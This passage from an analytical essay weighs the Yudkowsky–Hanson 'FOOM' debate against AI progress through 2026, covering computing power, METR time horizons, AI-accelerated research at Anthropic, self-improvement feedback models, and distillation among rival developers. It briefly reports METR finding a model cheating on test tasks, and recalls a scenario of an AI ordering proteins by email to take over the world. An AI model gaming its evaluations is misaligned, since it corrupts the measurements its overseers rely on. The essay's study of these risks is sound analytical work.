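Specialised systems still exist, and one of them succeeded at a task that Yudkowsky had imagined for a general AI. In 2011 he suggested that a newly powerful AI might solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, and then order proteins by email to help it take over the world. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which did little but predict these shapes, made a breakthrough in 2020. So a narrow tool can still be the first to solve an important problem, but Hanson was wrong to think that a broadly capable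 system would have to consist mostly of such tools.

### Computing power and better methods

Hanson shared the older researchers' view that AI advances mainly when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods at larger scale. In 2011, one of the successes he cited was Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He thought it had won by combining many small contributions.

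AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs, was a better example. The next year, it won a major competition with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Its main methods were not new, but running it on graphics processors let its developers train a much larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. That is 16 doublings, or about a 65,000-fold increase.

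Methods also improved, and the transformer is the best example for Yudkowsky's side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers trained both at different sizes and measured how much computing power each needed to predict text equally well.

| Comparison | Extra computing power the LSTM needed |
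|---|---|
| Less accurate prediction | 7.9 times |
| More accurate prediction | 29 times |
| At the scale of training in 2017 | About 77 times |

The 77-fold saving from this one design change was equivalent to about three years of growth in computing power at the 2012–2020 pace (77 is a little over six doublings). There were other improvements too, so this figure does not measure the full contribution of better methods. But even this unusually important insight was worth much less than the total increase in computing power over those eight years.

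The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. Yudkowsky expected insights to make large computers unnecessary, but the transformer made them more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that other changes, including the choice between two common procedures for adjusting a network during training, gave about the same benefit at every scale.

The contribution of data is harder to separate from that of computing power. The number of operations needed to train a transformer is roughly

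6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. When developers use more computing power, they therefore usually do so partly by training on more text. This makes it difficult to divide progress into percentages for hardware, methods and data. It also suits Hanson's view fairly well, because he expected AI's abilities to come from both content and computing power.

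### Would 2008 have preferred the chips or the recipe?

A reader of the 2023 review objected that it overstated the importance of computing power. If researchers in 2008 had been sent modern AI chips, they would still have had to invent the transformer and learn how to train it, which the reader thought would take many years. If they had instead been sent the main research papers, they could have made rapid progress on their existing hardware. The reader guessed that with complete instructions, they could have trained a small language model within a year.

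On this view, researchers' time was the main limit for most of the period. Researchers had to think of experiments, write the code and understand the results, and faster chips helped with only part of that work. The reader added that if computing power had been the main obstacle, the organisations with the most money would have controlled all the best models. In practice, a technology company with the right experts could usually find enough money to build a model close to the best.

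The reviewer admitted he too would rather have the papers, but pointed out that AlexNet succeeded by running old methods on better hardware. He asked for an example of something important in modern AI that worked without much computing power.

A rough calculation supports both of them. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The reader's example of a small model, GPT-J, has six billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens. By the formula above, training it on that supercomputer would have taken between five and six months at full speed, and training GPT-3 would have taken ten years. Researchers with the recipe could therefore have discovered early that language models work, but would have needed much better hardware to build the ones that made the technology famous.

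The thought experiment shows that methods and hardware depend on each other, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team with a desktop computer. A desktop processor of the time, at perhaps 10¹¹ operations a second, would have taken about 100,000 years to train GPT-3.

The evidence on computing power strongly favours Hanson. Yudkowsky could answer that he was talking about a far better design than GPT-3, and about running a mind rather than training one. He has since said that AI used so much computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", who had not found more efficient methods. He may be right about what is possible in principle, but someone who believed him in 2008 would have expected small groups with clever ideas to lead the field, and would have been very surprised by the next decade.

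### Go without human games

The best evidence that machines can do without human knowledge came from Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from games by expert players, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasised that it reached a superhuman level after three days and had a simpler design, with a single network in place of the separate ones its predecessors used to suggest moves and judge positions. He counted the result against Hanson, though he admitted that he had not expected such fast progress himself and had lost money betting against it.

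Go is unusually easy to learn this way. A computer can play itself millions of times, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear winner. Nobody can simulate a business or a hospital so well. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, needed to learn from human games first.

Hanson replied in 2017 that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Older tools, such as programs for sorting lists and the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data, have long been superhuman. He thought most real problems would still require complicated combinations of such tools.

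Language models are stronger evidence, because they can do many more kinds of work, and they depend heavily on human knowledge. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written and choose the mixture carefully, deciding, for example, whether computer code should make up 5% or 15% of it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for work on architecture.

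This supports Hanson's belief that an AI would need what civilisation had already learned, but it undermines the conclusion he drew from that belief. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson might still be right if AIs could not quickly absorb the knowledge that people had gathered over centuries. Language models now absorb a great deal of it in a few months of training. The need for human knowledge did not slow AI down much, because so much of it was already on the Internet.

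Yudkowsky had expected an AI to learn from the Internet, but he imagined that a team would first discover how intelligence works and build a capable mind. In reality, an untrained transformer produces only nonsense, and it becomes capable by learning to predict human writing.

### Learning by trial and error

Since 2025, developers have relied more on a further stage of training, similar to AlphaGo Zero's, in which a language model practises on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through mathematical problems this way without first studying worked solutions prepared for that purpose.

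This shifts the evidence partly back towards Yudkowsky's view. AI systems have now proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove, whereas we might expect a model that only imitated people to level off near the best human work. In fields like mathematics, a model can produce knowledge that was not in its training data and then learn from it.

But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch, R1-Zero started as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of mathematics. Without that knowledge, it would almost never have found a correct solution, so there would have been almost nothing to reinforce. Trial and error has reduced the need for human examples of how to solve each problem, but leading models still get their general knowledge from people.

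It may also bring back some of the work that Hanson expected, because someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. This is fairly easy in programming, where a computer can run the code, and much harder in management or law. Wiblin warned that practice on work a computer can check might not make models much better at other work. In that case, developers might have to create training tasks for one occupation after another, much as Hanson imagined companies building a tool for each field. If the skills carry over, developers can avoid most of that work.

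### Where the complexity went

In his 2017 reply, Hanson suggested that the best evidence for or against his view would be how complex the most capable broad systems turned out to be. At the time, his only example was the human brain.

Language models have a mixed result on that test. Their basic design is simple enough to describe in a short paper and consists largely of the same kind of layer repeated many times. But GPT-3's 175 billion parameters made it one of the more complicated things people had built. Nearly all of its ability depends on the values of those parameters, since the same design with random values is useless.

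In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that if a mind's power came from a million little pieces, he would call most of them content, even if Yudkowsky preferred to call them architecture. On that definition, most of what makes a language model capable is content, as he predicted. But Hanson had expected many people to develop the pieces separately, whereas a language model acquires them in training, mostly through one general learning method. That method is close to the "master trick" that Yudkowsky said Hanson had to rule out.

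This mistake probably also contributed to Hanson's long timelines. When he asked veteran researchers how far their subfields had come, he treated each subfield as having its own distance to cover. That makes sense if every field needs its own tools and knowledge. But when a single method works for language, images and mathematics, progress in one field can quickly carry over to the others, and each field's slow progress in the past is much weaker evidence about the future.

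## Has progress been gradual?

AI has improved without any overnight jump, as Hanson expected, but much faster than he expected, and the pace picked up after 2024. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about what would happen once AI helped to build better AI. AI has now begun to do this on a modest scale, but it is too early to tell which of them was right.

### Smooth, steady and slow

"Gradual" can mean smooth (without sudden jumps), steady (at a constant rate) or slow (at a low rate). Hanson's prediction that AI would advance mostly in small steps was about smoothness. His estimate of a century or more also required progress to be steady and slow.

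Smooth progress can be very fast. Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months for 28 months, then every four months for another 28. It grows 16-fold in the first period and 128-fold in the second, or about 2,000-fold altogether, yet it never grows by more than about 4% in a week. Someone who checked every week would never notice a jump, even though the quantity grows eightfold in a year during the faster period.

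### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Hanson in 2019, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends. The group measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one metre a year and a new machine beat it by 120 metres, the jump would be 120 years.

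AI Impacts (2015, since updated) looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten events that clearly produced jumps worth more than a century of progress at past rates, five that produced jumps worth between ten and a hundred years, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. This fits Hanson's view that most progress comes in small steps, with an occasional larger one, though ten large jumps in 37 trends is more than a sceptic about jumps might expect. Because the group was looking for jumps, its trends probably contain more of them than technology in general. The ten events are also spread over the whole history of these technologies, so the chance of a large jump in a given trend in any one year is much lower than ten in 37.

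If jumps are measured in years of progress, a ten-year jump is almost impossible in a fast-moving field. When something doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. To jump that far, AI would have to go straight from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a person more than a working year. A better test for AI is whether any model has arrived many months ahead of the trend.

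### Measuring AI in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of this progress. It times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and has an AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, and the AI usually finishes much sooner, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

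In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Readers could have forecast the time horizons of later models by extending the trend from that model's release in February 2025. The table compares that forecast with METR's measurements, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collected in October 2026.

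| Model | Release | Forecast from the seven-month trend | METR's measurement (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.2 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.0 hours | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) |
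| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3.3 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

All six models beat the forecast, which is below METR's range of uncertainty in every case. The comparison is rough because METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but progress was clearly faster than the trend implied. METR now estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158 days. At that rate they grow about 7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older pace.

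Even so, no model in the table made a great leap. The largest step came when Claude Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's time horizon about two months later. At the newer rate, the time horizon doubles every four months or slightly more, so Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead of the trend. The two models' ranges overlap, so even this jump may be a measurement error. Claude Mythos Preview set the next record and was almost exactly on trend.

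METR is running short of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Results also depend on how cheating is counted. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

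The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which AI agents wrote changes to real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic checks. An employer would also want an AI that succeeds more than half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon falls from 17.4 hours at a 50% chance of success to about 3.1 hours at 80%.

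### Faster since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is a broader measure. It combines models' results on many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. A point on the scale has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work, but the index can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single test.

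Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index, METR's time horizons and two sets of results that its researchers compiled, one for mathematics and one for a programming test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. To see which worked best, they fitted each curve to the results of models released by a certain date, checked how well it predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then repeated this with later dates.

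A single straight line (for time horizons, a constant doubling time) did poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump when they appeared in 2024, and they have improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This is the clearest break in the recent record, and nobody could have drawn the second line in 2023 because reasoning models didn't exist yet.

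WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models much for these conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

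The acceleration could also be temporary. Developers got large gains by spending more on training through trial and error, but they can't keep multiplying that spending once it makes up much of their budget. For that reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If that happens, 2024 will look like one of Hanson's occasional larger steps.

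### When AI helps to build AI

Yudkowsky expected a local explosion because an AI that improved itself would then be better at making the next improvement. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

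METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But they couldn't freely explore the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

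The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

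METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

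Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An economist would want this information to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

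Anthropic's statements changed between August and November. Its public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller private version put the central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

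### Why it could be ordinary feedback

Many technologies help people improve them. Engineers design new computers on old ones, and a successful product earns money that its maker can spend on research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Because this kind of feedback is common, an economist can accept that AI speeds up AI research and still expect no explosion.

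The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make another one half as large. The improvements then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2. More generally, if each improvement leads to another *f* times as large, and *f* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *f*) times the original. In a standard growth model, the same multiplier applies to the long-run rate of progress if staff and computing power keep growing as before. An *f* of one half would therefore double the rate and leave it there, which is consistent with what METR found at Anthropic. If *f* is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds staff or chips.

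Nine economists tried to estimate this strength. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

*f* = (return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (AI ability gained from better methods).

They put the return to research at about 1, since both research effort and the efficiency of AI methods have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5, with AI ability measured on Epoch AI's index. The feedback would therefore reach 1 if each extra point on the index made research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold it would have to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

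The economists think the real effect has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That gain works out to 9% per point, so the feedback is about 0.6. This is already strong enough to make progress about 2.4 times as fast in the long run, but too weak to cause an explosion.

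The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from employees' impressions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that AI had sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. METR researcher Kwa (2026) noted that Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before, and inferred that its researchers were more than twice as productive. If they were exactly twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point and the feedback only about 0.3.

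Weak links could also reduce the feedback as AI improves. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45%, and even if that part became free, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for this reason. AI quickly improves whatever it is good at, and further growth then depends on the rest, which might be human judgement, data, or computing power for experiments.

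### Why it could be the start of an explosion

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may help much more than earlier ones did. If engineers' entire fourfold increase came over the last 8 of the 16 points, their gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing. They cite a test of research decisions in which Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

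According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI that designs its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

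An explosion might also look unremarkable at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing how strongly better AI helps research with how quickly further progress gets harder. An industry that has crossed the threshold may accelerate very little at first, and more staff or chips can speed up progress without moving an industry across it. The speed of progress alone therefore can't show whether an industry has crossed the threshold.

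An explosion could also be spread across several laboratories rather than local to one. Suppose two laboratories each have feedback of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could keep accelerating alone, but together they could, because their combined feedback is 1.1. This kind of explosion would resemble Hanson's new growth mode more than Yudkowsky's single project, unless one developer was pulling away from the others.

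### What would tell the two apart

Suppose two quantities each take four months to double for the first time. The first keeps doubling every four months. Each doubling of the second takes 10% less time than the one before, so it would reach infinity after 40 months. After a year, the first has grown by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of about 10, a difference that would be hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's. After two years, the factors are 64 and about 400, and after three years they are 512 and nearly four million. One or two more years of data could therefore be much more informative than all the data so far.

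Better measurements could give an earlier answer. Developers could randomly give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much each group achieves. If the gain per index point rose from 9% to well above 15%, the case for an explosion would become much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how quickly their methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, economists could check whether progress is faster than the growth in staff and chips.

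In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build a new AI model also limits growth. Even with unlimited research effort, a self-amplifying improvement can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the strength of the feedback. With feedback of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. The explosion Yudkowsky described might take weeks or hours. For that to happen, developers would first have to shorten the cycle to days or less, or the feedback would have to become enormously stronger.

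Finally, AI progress might speed up only in programming and mathematics. If AI became much better at improving its own test scores but hardly any better at running a shop or managing a project, there could be an explosion in AI research with little effect on most of the economy. To find out, researchers need tests of long, messy work that cover as many generations of models as existing coding tests do.

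### Scoring the prediction

Hanson was right, at least up to December 2026, that AI would not suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. This is only weak evidence for his view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky set no date for such a jump. AI's slow progress through the stage where it is useful but far from dominant is better evidence for Hanson. People have watched AI improve, bought it and used it in research for several years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might pass through this stage in weeks or hours.

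Hanson was wrong about the rate, because he assumed that AI would keep advancing at its old speed. Progress has since become much faster, and sped up again after 2024. This is largely the same mistake as his century estimate, so it shouldn't count against him twice. But the faster rate also makes smooth progress less reassuring, because 7-fold annual growth gives little warning to a government that needs three years to pass a law.

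How much AI speeds up AI research could still decide the argument either way. If Anthropic's pace levels off at about twice the old rate, or other parts of research become the bottleneck, Hanson's comparison with Engelbart's tools will have held up well. If the pace rises from two to three to five times the old rate while staff and computing power grow no faster than before, Yudkowsky will have been right about the force he thought most important, even if many companies share in the gains.

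## Has progress been shared among many developers?

Several AI developers have stayed within months of one another in capability, and improvements have spread fairly easily among them. Hanson predicted this better than Yudkowsky did. But the leading group is much smaller than the community of developers Hanson described, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. The leaders also publish less than they used to, and some rivals now learn from them without permission.

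### Why Hanson expected nobody to get far ahead

Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as car designs had. He argued in December 2008 that a popular design tends to become more popular because suppliers and customers have adapted to it. Competitors then settle for small variations on it, and anyone who insists on an unusual design is marginalized.

Standards also let many companies use the same improvement. The inventor of a better tyre can sell it to every carmaker whose wheels are the standard size. Hanson expected the same of AI. He imagined a large community of developers with real customers, similar designs and shared content. Such an industry might improve very quickly, but no project could easily get far ahead of the others, because most of what it used would come from outside and be available to its rivals too.

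He thought leaks would help keep developers level, and suggested that those who feared losing the race could own shares in one another. Something like this has happened with Google, which owns part of Anthropic while competing with it.

Hanson also considered a project working alone that had twenty deep insights, each of which made its system twice as effective. The total improvement would be 2²⁰, or about a million-fold. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for the project to take over the world, and he had seen no sign of such a rapid series of insights in AI research.

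### Two minds and an apple

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AIs to trade what they had learned. He argued that when two AIs first see an apple, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same program. They could work out a common vocabulary by looking at the same objects together, but this would take effort, especially if their designs differed. He expected most developers to find it easier to collect raw data and let their own AI learn from it, even more so as computing power became cheaper.

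He thought improvements to an AI's program would be just as hard to sell for use in an AI with a different program. The project that made them would therefore keep the benefits and any later improvements built on them.

Yudkowsky accepted that a major new algorithm might be worth selling. But an AI that could understand and install it would already be able to do AI research. In *Hard Takeoff*, he expected the real explosion to start at about that point, so trade would begin too late to keep rivals level.

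He also objected that, even if Hanson is right about trade between AIs, people would be "like a country that no one can invest in", because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Sharing could keep any one AI project from outrunning the others, but the AI industry as a whole could still outrun everyone else.

### From many designs to one

The variety of approaches that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences in 2008 has mostly disappeared. Most developers now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help them all. Chip designers benefit too, because most of their customers need the same kinds of calculation.

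Yudkowsky had softened his view a little by 2011, when he noted that chess programmers had gained from sharing techniques, but he kept his general position. Hanson's forecast was better. He inferred from his theory that one design would probably win, though he didn't say which.

The transformer is the standard design for now, but if a laboratory discovered a far more efficient one and kept it secret, its rivals' shared experience with transformers would be worth much less.

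### How improvements travel

Publication has been the most important way progress has spread. When Google published the transformer, it gave every rival a design that needed much less computing power, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that later competed with Google's own.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, though one has since returned. People who leave can't take a trained model with them, but they remember which experiments failed, so their new employer doesn't have to repeat them.

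Developers can also reuse trained networks. A network trained to classify photographs is a good starting point for other visual tasks, and engineers reuse language networks such as Google's BERT in the same way. They can even merge two networks by averaging their parameters. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of image generators that developers had adapted in different ways from the same original.

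Averaging works there because the two networks still represent things in much the same way. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to round shapes and the second to the colour red, while in another network the order is reversed. Both can recognise an apple, but if someone averages them, each unit responds weakly to both roundness and redness, and the merged network may recognise nothing. So Yudkowsky's apple example describes separately trained networks quite well.

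But developers found a way around the problem. Language models from different companies all read and write ordinary text, so one can pass information to another by writing it down. Human language turned out to be good enough for this, although Yudkowsky thought it would take an immense amount of work to create a language in which two different AIs could exchange even facts about the world.

Yudkowsky was also partly right that developers would repeat the learning rather than trade its results. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that nobody bothers to join language models together because they have learned from nearly the same huge body of text and know the same things. This supports Yudkowsky's prediction about trade but not the conclusion he drew from it, because rivals can stay close without trading if they can all learn from the same Internet.

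### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is the most direct way to pass on what a model has learned. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Collecting the answers can cost much less than developing the model that gave them. If that model needed a thousand attempts to learn to solve a type of problem, a rival developer might get a worked solution by asking once.

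In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had made development faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

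Some of the dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek could have used these two only after mid-2025, perhaps for later versions of V3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless on September 9. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique by which models learn from one another and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use it, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

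Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

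The two governments disagree about whether distillation is fair, but both describe knowledge passing from one company's AI to another's, which Yudkowsky expected to be very difficult. Distillation resembles the leaks Hanson described more than the trade, because the American companies forbid rivals to use their models this way. It also depends on access to those models, and the three agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If this works, or if the leading companies stop selling their best models, companies that rely on distillation will fall further behind.

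### How far apart are the developers?

Epoch AI has scored models from many companies on its general index of ability. The table gives examples from January to May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Release | Score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 (155.8–167.5) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 (154.4–164.9) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 (153.1–164.1) |
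| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 (151.5–163.7) |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | April 2026 | 150.2 (147.0–159.1) |
| Z.AI (China) | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) |

OpenAI's models gained about one point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At that pace, the other three American companies were about three or four months behind OpenAI, and the Chinese companies about eight or nine. The ranges are wide enough that the order of the American companies is uncertain.

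Other tests can show larger leads. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 was about 20 percentage points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. The best score had risen by about three points a month over the previous year, so the lead was equal to six or seven months of progress.

Researchers have more carefully studied the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gap also roughly indicates the one between the United States and China. Besides its index, Epoch AI has compared the two groups on narrower abilities, listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, including eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured how much earlier a closed model had reached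 the level of each record-setting open model.

| Source | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Another general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months, down from 9.8 in December 2024 |
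| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The lower figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch AI's method also makes the lag look smaller because it starts counting when closed models had clearly passed an open model's level, not when they first came close to it. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored slightly above GPT-5, which was over eight months older, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. A lag of six to ten months is therefore more realistic than three or four.

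Even a ten-month lead is short compared with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one project gets far ahead of everyone else. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in January 2025, but that by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. The trailing developers, who had earlier achieved impressive test scores, were now competing for Anthropic's customers.

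### What happens to the price

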